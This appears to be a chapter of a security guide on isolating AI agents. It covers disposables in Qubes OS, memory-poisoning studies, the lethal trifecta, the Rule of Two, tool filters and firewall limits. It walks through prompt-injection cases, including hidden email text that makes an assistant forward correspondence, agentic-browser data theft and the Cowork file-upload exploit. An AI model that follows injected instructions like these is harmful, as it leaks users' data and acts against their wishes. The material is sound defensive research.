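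An operating system gives each running program its own memory, so one program can read a customer list and pass only the number of customers to a second program, without exposing the names. If an agent calls a tool for each of these steps, the first tool's whole output usually enters the model's context. The model can then draw on all of that output, including any instructions an attacker has hidden there, when it writes the input for the second tool.

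Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate separation of this kind in any of four open-source agents. OpenClaw is a popular assistant that runs on the user's computer and can install new abilities, called skills. IronClaw is a similar agent designed for security, and Nanobot is one designed to be small. NemoClaw, from the chip company Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

The researchers tried 16 attacks on each agent, using malicious skills or messages. They restored a clean copy of the system before each test and monitored the kernel to see what the agent actually did. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

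| Agent | Successful attacks on the agent's host system (of 5) | Successful attacks across users or skills (of 5) | All successful attacks (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| IronClaw | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Nanobot | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| NemoClaw | 1 | 5 | 11 |

Four of IronClaw's tests and one of Nanobot's did not apply because the agents lacked the relevant features. NemoClaw's container blocked four of the five attacks on the host system, such as attempts to steal credentials. It blocked none of the attacks across users or skills, in which one user might get another's secret from the agent. These attacks mostly exploited shared files and conversation records, so they do not directly measure the danger of a shared context.

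In another test, closer to the recycling article, the researchers put a command in a file and asked the agent to read the file. OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, all using the open model Qwen3.5, carried out the command, even though NemoClaw was running entirely inside a container. The attack failed when the researchers ran OpenClaw with two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 instead, although they did not adapt it to those models. Whether the text steered OpenClaw depended on the model, as one would expect if isolation does not affect the context.

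The office owner could put the browser, mail and shopping tools in three qubes and connect one assistant to all of them. Malware in the browser's qube would then have no direct access to the mailbox. But the assistant would read the recycling article and the supplier's email in the same context, and hidden text in the article could lead it to misuse the mail tool. To get the separation that Qubes gives ordinary applications, the owner would need a separate loop and context for each errand, and a safe way to pass results between them.

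## What deleting a disposable erases and what survives

The office owner could start a new virtual machine for each errand and delete it afterward, so that each errand has its own loop and context. Qubes provides disposables for this. Deleting a disposable removes any malware inside it, but by then an agent steered by a prompt injection may have sent an email or saved an instruction outside the disposable.

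### The life of a disposable

A new disposable gets its programs from an ordinary template, as app qubes do. Its home folder, including the browser's start page, comes from a disposable template, which is an app qube with one extra setting turned on. Qubes OS's *Disposable implementation* explains that none of a disposable's storage volumes save their changes at shutdown, so the next disposable starts from the template again.

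Suppose the owner right-clicks an attachment in the work qube and opens it in a disposable.

1. The work qube sends a qrexec request for a new disposable.
2. Qubes checks the work qube's `default_dispvm` setting, which can name a disposable template, point to the system-wide default, or be empty.
3. Qubes starts a machine with a name such as disp1234 and opens the file there.
4. When the owner closes the program, the machine shuts down and Qubes removes it.

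If the owner edits a file opened in a disposable and saves the changes, the new version overwrites the original in the work qube, according to Qubes OS's *How to use disposables*.

The `default_dispvm` setting also affects network access. By default, a disposable uses the network and firewall settings of its disposable template, which may differ from those of the qube that requested it. Qubes OS's *Disposable customization* warns that a qube restricted to the Tor network could therefore open a disposable that connects to the internet directly. The owner can also protect a qube by choosing a disposable template with no network connection, so that attachments open offline.

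A named disposable keeps its name and settings after shutdown but loses its data. This suits service qubes such as sys-net, because qrexec policies can refer to a fixed name. But a named disposable keeps running after the user closes the first program. Whonix, a project that provides Tor-based qubes, warns in *Qubes Disposables* that data from earlier activities stays in the disposable until the user shuts it down.

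Whonix also describes a Qubes bug, since fixed, that could start the disposable template instead of the disposable the user had asked for. Anything malicious the user picked up while browsing might then have become part of every later disposable.

Deleting a disposable does not protect against forensic recovery. Disposables do not run entirely in memory, so an expert with access to the computer might recover traces from its disk. Users have been asking for a fix since 2013. The Qubes developers recommend Tails, an operating system designed to leave no trace, to users who need this protection. Whonix recommends encrypting the whole disk. The traces could expose the owner's secrets if someone takes the laptop, but a leftover fragment of a malicious web page cannot steer an agent unless something puts it back into the agent's context.

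### Preloading in Qubes 4.3

Disposables used to start so slowly that some people avoided them. Qubes 4.3, released in December 2025, can prepare them in advance (Qubes OS, 2025). It starts a few disposables in the background, reduces their memory to roughly what they need, pauses them and hides them from the user. When the user asks for a disposable, Qubes wakes one and begins preparing a replacement.

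Pausing preloaded disposables saves processor time and prevents scheduled jobs from altering them before they are used. It also helps Qubes avoid handing out the same disposable twice, since waking one marks it as used. If the user updates the template, Qubes replaces the waiting disposables with new ones.

The developers considered two other methods. Qubes 3.2 restored disposables from a saved image of a running machine, but after a change to the template, the next disposable could take more than two and a half minutes to start. Xen can also copy a running machine, and a 2022 demonstration averaged 0.745 milliseconds per copy. The copies were fast because they delayed loading most of their memory, which would slow them down later. They also shared too much information with the original.

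Preloading makes it more practical to use one machine per task. If an assistant opened each of a dozen recycling articles in its own disposable, malware in one article could not affect the next. Without preloading, the assistant would have to wait for a dozen machines to start. However, every preloaded machine uses memory, and Qubes stops preparing more when free memory runs low. An assistant that requests disposables faster than Qubes can replace them will have to wait for one to start normally.

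### Deletion comes after the action

Suppose the owner runs the assistant's whole loop in a disposable and gives it access to the mailbox. The supplier's email contains the hidden request to forward the last month's correspondence, along with an instruction to send invoices to a new address from now on.

| Time | Event | Effect of deleting the machine later |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The assistant starts in a clean disposable | |
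| 9:01 | It reads the supplier's email | Erases the local copy, but the email stays in the mailbox |
| 9:02 | The hidden text steers the model | Ends the session, though the provider may keep the conversation |
| 9:03 | The assistant forwards the correspondence | None |
| 9:04 | It saves the new invoice address to its memory | None if the memory is stored elsewhere |
| 9:10 | Qubes deletes the disposable | |

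The attacker has the correspondence seven minutes before the deletion. Deleting the disposable doesn't undo a purchase either. The shop might agree to cancel an order for a printer, but the owner would have to notice the order first.

Deletion can also destroy evidence. If the only record of the assistant's actions is inside the disposable, the owner loses that record at 9:10. A log stored elsewhere would help, but Anthropic's engineers point out that after a successful injection, the log contains only an authorised request that succeeded.

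The next clean disposable faces the same attack if the assistant reads the supplier's email again, even if the assistant has no memory. After the February exercise in which a pasted prompt made Claude Code steal credentials, Anthropic's staff shared the prompt in a Slack discussion. Someone then noticed that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the staff added a unique marker to the thread to tell if an agent picked up the prompt.

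### What survives outside the machine

Deletion ends every program running in the disposable, including malware. It also erases downloaded files, newly installed software and the browser's local cookies. The following can survive because they are stored elsewhere.

| Surviving state | How the attack can continue |
|---|---|
| Product memory, such as saved preferences | The software adds it to the context of a later session |
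| Instruction files, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md | The agent loads them when it starts |
| Mounted folders | The next agent opens a document that the last one altered |
| Committed code | The next machine downloads the project and runs it |
| Remote accounts | A new forwarding rule in the mailbox keeps working with no agent running |
| Unexpired tokens | An attacker with a copy can use it until it expires or someone revokes it |

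Deletion has to be combined with other steps, such as revoking tokens, because erasing a login cookie from the disposable does not end the session on the shop's server. Anthropic gives each Cowork virtual machine its own token with limited permissions and can revoke that token without logging the user out.

Committed code can be dangerous as soon as a clean machine opens it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project run code before the user had agreed to trust it. In the simplest case, an attacker added a settings file to a shared project, and Claude Code ran a command from that file at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. A new disposable would have downloaded the same file and run the command again. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer, but a user who trusts the project may still say yes.

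Stored text can also gain authority when it is loaded back into the context. When a conversation becomes too long for the context, the agent's software asks a model to summarise the earlier part (compaction). Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and each time the software inserted the summary as if it were a message from the user. If the agent can edit a project instruction file, the software may insert that file in the same way in the next session.

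This matters for defences that use the user's messages to decide what the agent may do. In one test, the user named an account for the rent, a malicious notice gave a different account as an ordinary fact, and the user then asked the agent to pay. When the defence worked from a summary, it allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model writing the rules and 59% with another, but it never did so when it worked from the user's own words.

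Fei and colleagues propose giving the defence exact, authenticated copies of the user's messages while the agent keeps reading the summary. No attack succeeded in 40 AgentDojo runs with this change. The change cannot help if the user asks the agent to take the account number from a document, because a forged document may look exactly like a real one.

### How often agents store and follow poisoned memories

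Memory poisoning means planting text in an agent's long-term memory so that it affects later sessions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways the text can get in. An agent may save something because the text asks it to, or because its standing instructions tell it to keep useful information. It may also save a summary of a long conversation, or turn a finished task into a reusable skill.

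The researchers built a benchmark of 3,240 attacks and ran it on OpenClaw and on Hermes, another personal assistant, both using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. In the first session, the agent did an ordinary task involving a malicious document, web page or email. A second model checked whether the attacker's instruction had reached the agent's memory. If it had, the researchers opened a new session, asked a related question, and checked whether the agent followed the instruction. The "followed" columns below count only attacks that had reached the memory.

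| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: followed | Hermes: stored | Hermes: followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Order triggered by a likely reply, such as "yes" | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact that seems worth keeping | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
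| Fake record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Task that becomes a malicious skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

An attack has about a 5% chance of getting through both stages in OpenClaw and a 43% chance in Hermes, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results. Both agents used the same model, so the difference comes from how they handle memory. Hermes saves more freely and puts its saved memory into the context at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves saved memory only when the model calls a search tool.

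The results may not carry over to stronger models. The test was also artificial because the agents received emails and web pages as blocks of text labelled untrusted instead of fetching them with their tools. Hermes still stored most of the attacks, even though the label should make agents more careful.

An experiment closer to the office owner's situation had worse results. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) gave email assistants a simulated working week of messages and meetings, then sent them malicious emails and calendar invitations. One email claimed that a colleague's address had changed, so that the assistant would later write to the attacker. Across five memory systems and four models, the assistants stored about 98% of the attacks, and the poisoned memories changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time. Most of the models were small and cheap,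 such as GPT-5.4-mini.

### Why filters miss false memories

Many of these attacks contain no instruction for a filter to find. When Torres and colleagues asked a ChatGPT model to look for prompt injections, it caught 85% of the attacks written as orders but only 6% of those written as facts or polite requests. Dash and colleagues' best detector caught 84% of the more obvious attacks and 43% of the subtler ones.

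Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested how much damage plain false statements could do. The test used Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi's company develops, and 120 questions about long chat histories. For each question, a model wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's music account. These made up 1.2% of the stored memories but reduced the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%. Aegis's filter caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test, but it let all 360 false memories through, because recognising them would have required already having the right answers.

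Torres and colleagues had more success with a stricter check. In their strictest design, a model scores each possible memory on seven points, including its source and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. A second model looks for signs that the attack has manipulated the first, and another check screens memories when the agent retrieves them. The attacks' average success rate fell below 12% on three models and to 20% on the fourth. For the memory system they report in most detail, the agent's answers became only slightly less accurate. But the attackers did not know about the defence, and a real attacker could write emails designed to score well.

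### Using a memory's origin

A memory system can also record where each item came from and give less weight to outside sources. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports that this resists poisoning better than judging the text alone, which can give a confident-sounding injection a high trust score.

Aegis ranks memories by a weighted sum of several scores, including similarity to the question and trust in the source. The user's own conversations get a trust score of 0.7, and outside material gets 0. Let *w*ₜ be the weight on trust and *w*ₛ the weight on similarity. With the other scores equal, an outside memory ranks first only if its similarity advantage is greater than

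0.7 × *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ.

With the original weights of 0.15 and 0.60, the false memories needed an advantage of 0.175. They had an advantage of 0.32 because they repeated the wording of the questions, so the defence made almost no difference. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the required advantage to 0.544, and correct answers recovered from 30% to 47.5%.

The new weights made the system much less accurate when the true information came from outside. In a test with no attack, Karunanidhi labelled the memories containing the right answers as untrusted. Correct answers fell from 86% to 4%, and the system nearly always responded that it did not know. An office assistant would have the same problem, because delivery dates, prices and changes of address come from other people. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved memories that can come from outside,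 but has not tested this.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) instead describes a system that lets the agent remember outside information but restricts how the agent can use it. The system labels each memory by the channel it arrived through, and the label stays when the agent rewrites the text. Otherwise, the agent could read a malicious web page, summarise it, and later treat the summary as its own trusted note.

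If the supplier's email gives a new bank account, the assistant can store the number and mention it to the owner, but it cannot pay into the account until either two independent trusted sources confirm the number or the owner approves that exact payment. Multiple copies of the same claim from the internet do not count as confirmation.

Louck tested the system with eight models. Without a defence, 84% of direct attacks succeeded, as did 68% of those that disguised the memory's origin. With the system, no attacks succeeded, and the agents completed as many legitimate tasks as before. That completion rate depended on confirmation, falling from 96% to 77% when Louck removed the ways to approve outside information.

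This protection requires extra confirmations from the owner, and the assistant can still repeat a false claim in an answer. The system also depends on correct labels. If an attacker takes over a trusted channel, the system mislabels the attacker's messages, although a payment based on an untrusted memory would still need a second source or the owner's approval.

### What defences cost when nobody is attacking

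Most of what an assistant remembers is harmless, so a defence that discards too much can be a daily nuisance. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran four defences on five long conversations that contained no attacks. The defences increased the agent's token use by 0% to 4.5%, and none caused a detectable loss of accuracy.

One defence had a model judge each memory when the agent retrieved it. Average accuracy held up, but the defence withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions, and a reviewer who checked 50 of the withheld memories found a good reason for withholding only two. The agent probably had other relevant memories or did not need the missing one. Withholding a memory might do more harm when someone relies on a single note, such as one about a delivery.

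Bhowmik's test provides little evidence about the drawbacks of checking where messages come from. The conversations had no origin labels, so the check treated everything as the user's own words and never blocked anything. An assistant that reads email would trigger such a check constantly.

Dash and colleagues recommend starting with narrow rules about what an agent may store. The owner could turn memory off completely for the recycling research, which does not depend on anything the assistant learned earlier. Restricting memory is harder for the supplier correspondence, because the assistant needs to remember delivery dates to be useful.

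## What a hijacked agent can do with its own permissions

A clean machine and an empty memory do not limit what an assistant can do during the errand. Malware in the untrusted qube has to escape from its virtual machine, or get a request past dom0, before it can read the office owner's mail. Hidden text in the supplier's email has to do neither, because the assistant that reads it already has the mailbox open and a tool for sending messages, both of which it needs to answer the supplier.

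### The confused deputy

Security researchers call a program a confused deputy if an outsider can trick it into misusing its legitimate authority. Norm Hardy described the standard example in 1988. A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept statistics about its use. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

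When an email assistant tries to send a message, the mail service checks that the assistant's token is valid and sends the message, whether the owner's request or hidden text prompted it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent is allowed to take there.

Programmers could fix the compiler by having it use the user's own rights for any file the user names. An agent is harder to fix because the owner's request and the attacker's text are both in the context when the model produces a tool call, and the call includes no record of which one caused it.

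### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can use an agent to steal data when the agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. A mail tool can supply all three by itself, because the mailbox holds private correspondence, strangers can write to it, and the agent can send messages from it.

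Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely. He does not trust products that claim to detect most injections, because catching 95% of attacks is not good enough in web security. Companies have usually fixed such leaks in their own products by blocking the route by which data leaves, but they cannot do this for users who connect tools from several suppliers.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of harm. Meta says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session. The name comes from a 2019 rule for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's programmers may combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, *Chromium Docs*, 2025).

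| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile input | exposure to untrusted content | processing untrustworthy inputs |
| Something to protect | private data | private data or sensitive systems |
| Means of harm | communicating externally | communicating externally or changing state |
| Harm covered | theft of data | theft of data and harmful actions |
| If a task needs all three | avoid the combination | start a new session, or have a person or another reliable check supervise |

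A hostile product review might lead the assistant to order ten printers. The Rule of Two covers this attack, because the shop account is a sensitive system and an order changes its state. The trifecta doesn't cover it, because the attack doesn't need to send any data out.

Meta describes three ways to protect an email agent. The agent could read messages only from trusted senders, work without any sensitive data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent may also switch between restrictions during a session. For example, it could browse the internet without access to private systems, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it gains access to those systems.

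Willison, in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), welcomed the rule because the trifecta had covered only data theft, but objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as "safe". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that an agent without access to sensitive systems can change only things that do not matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but someone still has to judge which systems are sensitive. For example, the owner's research notes may seem unimportant, but they matter to security if the office relies on them to dispose of its old computers.

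The security blog post *Agents Rule of Two* (mbgsec, 2025) asks how an agent should tell trusted emails from untrusted ones, and whether "changing state" includes writing to the agent's own memory. Both questions matter for the office. If a thief has taken over the supplier's account, the malicious email comes from a trusted sender. Memory creates a different gap because the rule counts properties within one session. The assistant could save a false address in a session where it isn't allowed to send anything, then use that address in a later session where it reads only trusted mail and is allowed to send. The rule covers this only if its user treats saved memories as untrusted input.

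Meta acknowledges that an agent can follow the rule and still give its user false information. An assistant that can't make payments could still falsely tell its owner that a supplier has a new bank account. Meta also acknowledges that people may approve a warning without reading it.

Anthropic's recent results raise the question of whether agents still need such rules. The company commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 injection scenarios on Claude Code's auto mode, in which software screens the agent's actions instead of asking the user to approve them. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. An Anthropic employee wrote that the company should have called its August 2026 announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that auto mode could stop an attack in which a project's ordinary-looking setup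 instructions install a malicious package. Another reason for caution is that Opus 5, without detectors, had a high failure rate in programming tasks against Gray Swan's stronger attacker.

### Attacks on agentic browsers

An agentic browser has a built-in AI agent that can open pages and act on them. The agent often uses the same cookies as the user, so it can access every account where the user is logged in. In January 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published attacks on several such browsers in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. The company did not name the products because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure.

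The researchers divided each system into four kinds of trust zone: the agent's context, the outside servers that run the model, each website the user visits, and the rest of the internet. They identified four ways data crosses between zones when it should not.

- **INJECTION:** Text from an untrusted source enters the agent's context.
- **CTX_IN:** Private data from a website or the browsing history enters the context.
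- **REV_CTX_IN:** Material in the context changes the user's state on a website or in the browser, for example by logging the user in.
- **CTX_OUT:** Data from the context leaves in a request to the outside.

INJECTION is enough to make an agent misinform its user. The researchers used a hostile document to make an agent state that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. With REV_CTX_IN added, an agent that was asked to summarize a web page silently logged the user in to the attacker's account. The user might then have typed private information into it. The researchers also found that an attacker could fill a user's browsing history with illegal sites.

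INJECTION and CTX_OUT together leaked the contents of the conversation. With CTX_IN as well, the agent could fetch private data from another site where the user was logged in, then send it to the attacker. The three together make up Willison's trifecta. In one variation, the agent searched for nearby restaurants, worked out the user's city from the personalised results, and leaked it, all without opening an account.

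Keeping websites apart would have stopped the theft from another site, but not the attack on Instagram. In that attack, the researchers sent the user a malicious direct message. When the user asked the agent to summarise the Instagram page or the latest message, the agent collected contacts' names or pieces of other messages and passed them on. It could do this through a web request or, if it had a tool for using the page, through Instagram's own chat.

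The hostile message and the private contacts were on the same site, behind the same login. Browsers' same-origin policy stops one website from reading another's data, but it does not separate different users' messages within a site. Trail of Bits proposes extending this policy to agents, though an agent restricted to Instagram could still send the names through Instagram's chat. A qube used only for Instagram would have the same weakness. The researchers warn that the problem affects any site that shows content from other people, including Slack, GitHub and Reddit.

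Trail of Bits showed that these attacks work but did not report how often they succeed. It found that the models' training did little to stop them. Newer models may do better, as Opus 5's browser results suggest.

### One agent or three

The office owner could give one assistant the mailbox, the shop account, the payment card and a browser, or use three separate agents for mail, shopping and research, each with its own context, memory and credentials. The table shows what an attacker could reach in each setup if hidden text gave them complete control of the agent that read it.

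| Source of the hidden text | One agent | Three agents | Likely harm with three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's email | mailbox, shop account, card, research notes | mailbox | sends correspondence to the attacker, or false messages to customers |
| Product review | mailbox, shop account, card, research notes | shop account, card | orders the wrong goods, or sends them to another address |
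| Recycling article | mailbox, shop account, card, research notes | research notes, browser | records false legal advice |

The split protects the mailbox from the product review. The shopping agent has no mail tool, and no email ever enters its context, so the review's author cannot get the emails even if the agent follows every instruction in the review. An attacker would need to break out of the compartment or find a way to pass instructions to the mail agent.

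The split does almost nothing against the supplier's email. This is the Instagram problem again, with an inbox instead of a social network. The mail agent has to read messages from outside, can see the correspondence, and can send replies, so the owner has deliberately put all three parts of the trifecta in one compartment.

An attacker can also use the mailbox to get into other compartments. Suppose the attacker enters the owner's address on the shop's "forgotten password" page. The shop emails a reset link, the hijacked mail agent forwards it, and the attacker logs in to the shop without touching the shopping agent. Willison gives forwarding password-reset emails as an example of what a hostile message might request. The owner could register the shop account under an address that the mail agent cannot read, or turn on a second login step that does not use email.

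Using three agents also makes more work for the owner. If the supplier's email mentions which printer cartridges the office needs, the shopping agent will not have that information unless the owner or another program passes it on.

### Cutting permissions for each errand

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, published by the security company Sophos, Ross McKerchar points out that sandboxing doesn't prevent abuse of the tools and credentials an agent needs for its job. The owner therefore has to limit the tools and credentials each agent receives.

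Logged-out browsing suits the recycling research. An agent without the user's cookies sees only what any stranger would see. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, the company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended logged-out mode for tasks that don't require the user's accounts. The assistant can also do most of the printer errand logged out, including reading reviews and comparing prices.

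Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's browsing tools in a separate browser that cannot use or change the owner's cookies, history or stored site data. This separation would have prevented the silent login and the theft of data from other logged-in sites, but it also removes much of the convenience that attracts people to agentic browsers. Users can get some of that convenience back by logging in again there when a task requires an account.

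The owner could have the agent place the order from a browser profile logged in only to the shop. A profile keeps its own cookies, so the agent cannot use the owner's mail login from there. But profiles share an operating system, so malware that exploits the browser may be able to read the others. Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers were weeks or months behind on Chromium's security updates, which makes such an attack easier. If the other accounts were in separate qubes, the attacker would also have to escape from the virtual machine to reach them.

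Read-only access limits what an agent can change. If the mail agent can read but not send, it can draft replies for the owner to check and send, but it can't reply automatically. The correspondence may still leak if the agent has any other outside connection, such as a tool that opens web addresses.

Services can also issue tokens that cover only certain actions and soon expire. A token for reading a calendar need not let the agent send invitations. McKerchar describes tokens that work for a single approved transaction, and tools that give the agent even less control. With these tools, a separate program holds the credential and accepts a fixed set of requests. The agent can choose a request and fill in the details, but it cannot change the web address or the login method. A hijacked agent can still misuse any request in the set. Developers also have to define a tool for every service, and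 the agent cannot do anything they did not foresee.

For the supplier's email, limiting what the assistant can read may help more than limiting whom it can write to. If a thief controls the supplier's account, a rule that allows replies only to the supplier sends them to the thief. But if the assistant can open only the conversation with that supplier, it has little to reveal that the thief cannot already read. The thief could still get the assistant to agree to a false delivery date or a higher price. The assistant also couldn't look up related messages from other people, so the owner would have to supply them.

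The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, notes in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that some products let users grant an agent tools for one task or allow access to sensitive information only once. The group considers it an open question how to grant each permission when a task needs it and withdraw it immediately afterwards. Many people want agents for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day, and would have to grant the same permissions each time.

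### Choosing the tools before reading anything

A program can also cut permissions automatically. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a "tool filter" on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Before the agent read any outside material, the model chose the tools it would need for the user's request, and the agent could use only those. If the user asked for a summary of some emails, for example, the agent received a tool for reading mail but none for sending it.

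The filter cut attack success from 47.7% to 7.5%, because many of the users' tasks only required reading, while the attacks required the agent to send or change something. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. If attacks had succeeded at the original rate in those cases and never in the others, the overall rate would have been about 8%, close to the measured 7.5%. The filter seems to have stopped nearly every attack that needed an extra tool and few of the rest.

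Debenedetti and colleagues describe other ways around it. A hostile hotel listing could get the agent to recommend that hotel without any extra tool. If the user gives the agent several tasks in the same context, hidden text could tell the agent to wait until it receives the right tool. The office owner can prevent this by starting a new context for each task.

More recent studies confirm that limiting an agent's tools helps, at least for older models. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) rescored AgentDojo's published GPT-4o runs on 76 tasks.

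| Defence | Successful attacks | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 67.1% |
| Marking outside text with delimiters | 40.2% | 69.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 25.4% | 82.9% |
| Injection detector | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Tool filter | 6.5% | 69.7% |

The tool filter didn't reduce the number of tasks the agent completed, but the detector stopped it from completing many legitimate ones. Shavit then tested stricter limits. A model wrote a plan for each task from the user's request and the list of available tools, and ordinary code checked every tool call against the plan. When the code checked only whether a tool was in the plan, 9.6% of attacks reached a harmful step, and the code blocked a call in 16.2% of harmless tasks. Always letting the agent read the user's own data reduced the share of harmless tasks with a blocked call to 8.8% without letting through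 any more harmful steps.

Also checking details such as the recipient reduced successful attacks to 4.3%. The share of blocked tasks stayed at 8.8%, but about a quarter of harmless tasks now contained a call flagged as suspicious. Enforcing the order of the steps cut attack success to 2.0% but raised the share of blocked tasks to 23.2%. Shavit could not safely exempt the tool for opening web pages, because a web address can carry stolen data. Exempting it raised attack success from 2.0% to 5.8%.

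Shavit got these figures by replaying old runs, which meant assuming that a blocked agent does not look for another route. They therefore probably overstate both the protection and the loss of usefulness. A live trial with GPT-5.2 could not settle the matter because the same attack failed in all 20 undefended runs. Twenty failures are too few to rule out a success rate of 10%, and a better attack might have worked.

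*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested defences using attacks that adapted to each one. A second model rewrote the hidden text over six rounds, with each version's success rate as its only feedback. On GPT-4o-mini, this raised the success rate against the detector PIGuard from zero to 28.0%. Progent, which writes rules for each task about the tools and arguments an agent may use, was much more effective. Attacks against it succeeded 7.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% without a defence. Progent reduced the share of completed tasks by at most 7 percentage points. DRIFT, which restricts the agent to a planned series of tool calls, reduced it by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5.

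Programming agents are harder to restrict with a list of tools, because a single tool for running commands can do so many things. *VeriGrey* (2026) added a tool filter to Gemini CLI, Google's programming agent. With the filter, the agent still produced a code change for every task. The filter stopped many attacks, but the paper's method still completed five of the attacker's tasks.

AgentDojo may also make tool lists look more practical than they are. According to *AgentDyn* (2026), only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of what it finds. An assistant that learns from the supplier's email that it must fill in a customs form could not have chosen the tool for the form in advance.

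Attacks succeed more often when the user's request is vague. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had left open. With no defence, the standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the request left the action itself to outside content, such as a to-do list on a web page. The rates for the two more specific groups were 63.9% and 43.3%. The defences Progent and DRIFT kept attack success at or below 11% in every group, but for many of the vaguest requests they allowed only read-only tools. Under such rules, an office owner who asks the assistant to "deal with the inbox" would get little more than a summary. If the owner instead asks it to tell the supplier that Thursday is fine for the delivery, the request specifies the action and the recipient, so the software can allow that one reply and block everything else.

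## How data leaves through permitted network connections

An agent that can run code may be able to open its own network connections even when its tools are limited. The office owner might therefore set the work qube's firewall to allow connections only to the mail server. This may not keep the correspondence from leaving, because Qubes OS's *Data leaks* warns that the Qubes firewall is "not intended to be a leak-prevention mechanism."

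### What the Qubes firewall can stop

Sys-firewall enforces the rules, so malware in the work qube cannot switch them off. The rules apply to IP addresses. According to Qubes OS's *Firewall*, if the user enters a domain name, Qubes looks up its address when the rules take effect, not for each new connection. The rule may therefore fail for a large service whose address keeps changing.

The developers give the example of a mail qube that may connect only to its mail server. An attacker sends an encrypted message that exploits a bug in the decryption program and takes over the qube. The easiest way to steal the mail is then to email it to the attacker. The firewall allows this because the message goes to the permitted server, which delivers it.

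The attacker might instead use a covert channel, which carries data through something not meant for communication. If the attacker has also taken over sys-net, which has unrestricted network access, malware in the mail qube could pass data to malware in sys-net through the processor's cache. Laboratory versions of such channels may reach "a few tens of bits/sec". At 30 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key would take about nine seconds and a megabyte of email about three days. The developers don't know whether this would work on a real system, where many programs share the cache. The attacker would also need malware written specifically for Qubes.

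They distinguish three types of leak:

- **Intentional leaks:** malicious software sends data out of a qube, over the network or through a covert channel.
- **Intentional sniffing:** malicious software in one qube works out a secret held in another, for example from the timing of an encryption program.
- **Unintentional leaks:** ordinary software gives away private data through a bug or by design, as when a program sends an error report.

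The Qubes firewall fully protects against unintentional leaks, and so does disconnecting the qube from the network. The developers do not guarantee that either measure will stop malware from deliberately sending data out of the qube, or stop malware in another qube from reading its data through side channels.

An agent that follows an injected instruction to send data out causes an intentional leak, even though its software is not malicious. If the agent can read the data and has a mail tool or a web connection, it can send the data out without sniffing for it or using a covert channel.

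### The Cowork upload

Claude Cowork's first version ran the agent in a virtual machine, and a proxy let it connect only to a short list of domains. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, the security company PromptArmor showed in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* how to steal files from it anyway.

1. The user gave Cowork access to a folder of confidential property documents.
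2. The user added a Word file of the kind people share online. It posed as a skill, a set of instructions for a type of task, and contained a prompt injection in white, one-point text.
3. The user asked Cowork to analyse the documents with the skill, so Claude read the hidden text.
4. Claude ran a command that uploaded the largest available file to Anthropic's file storage service. The command included an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account, which the hidden text had supplied.
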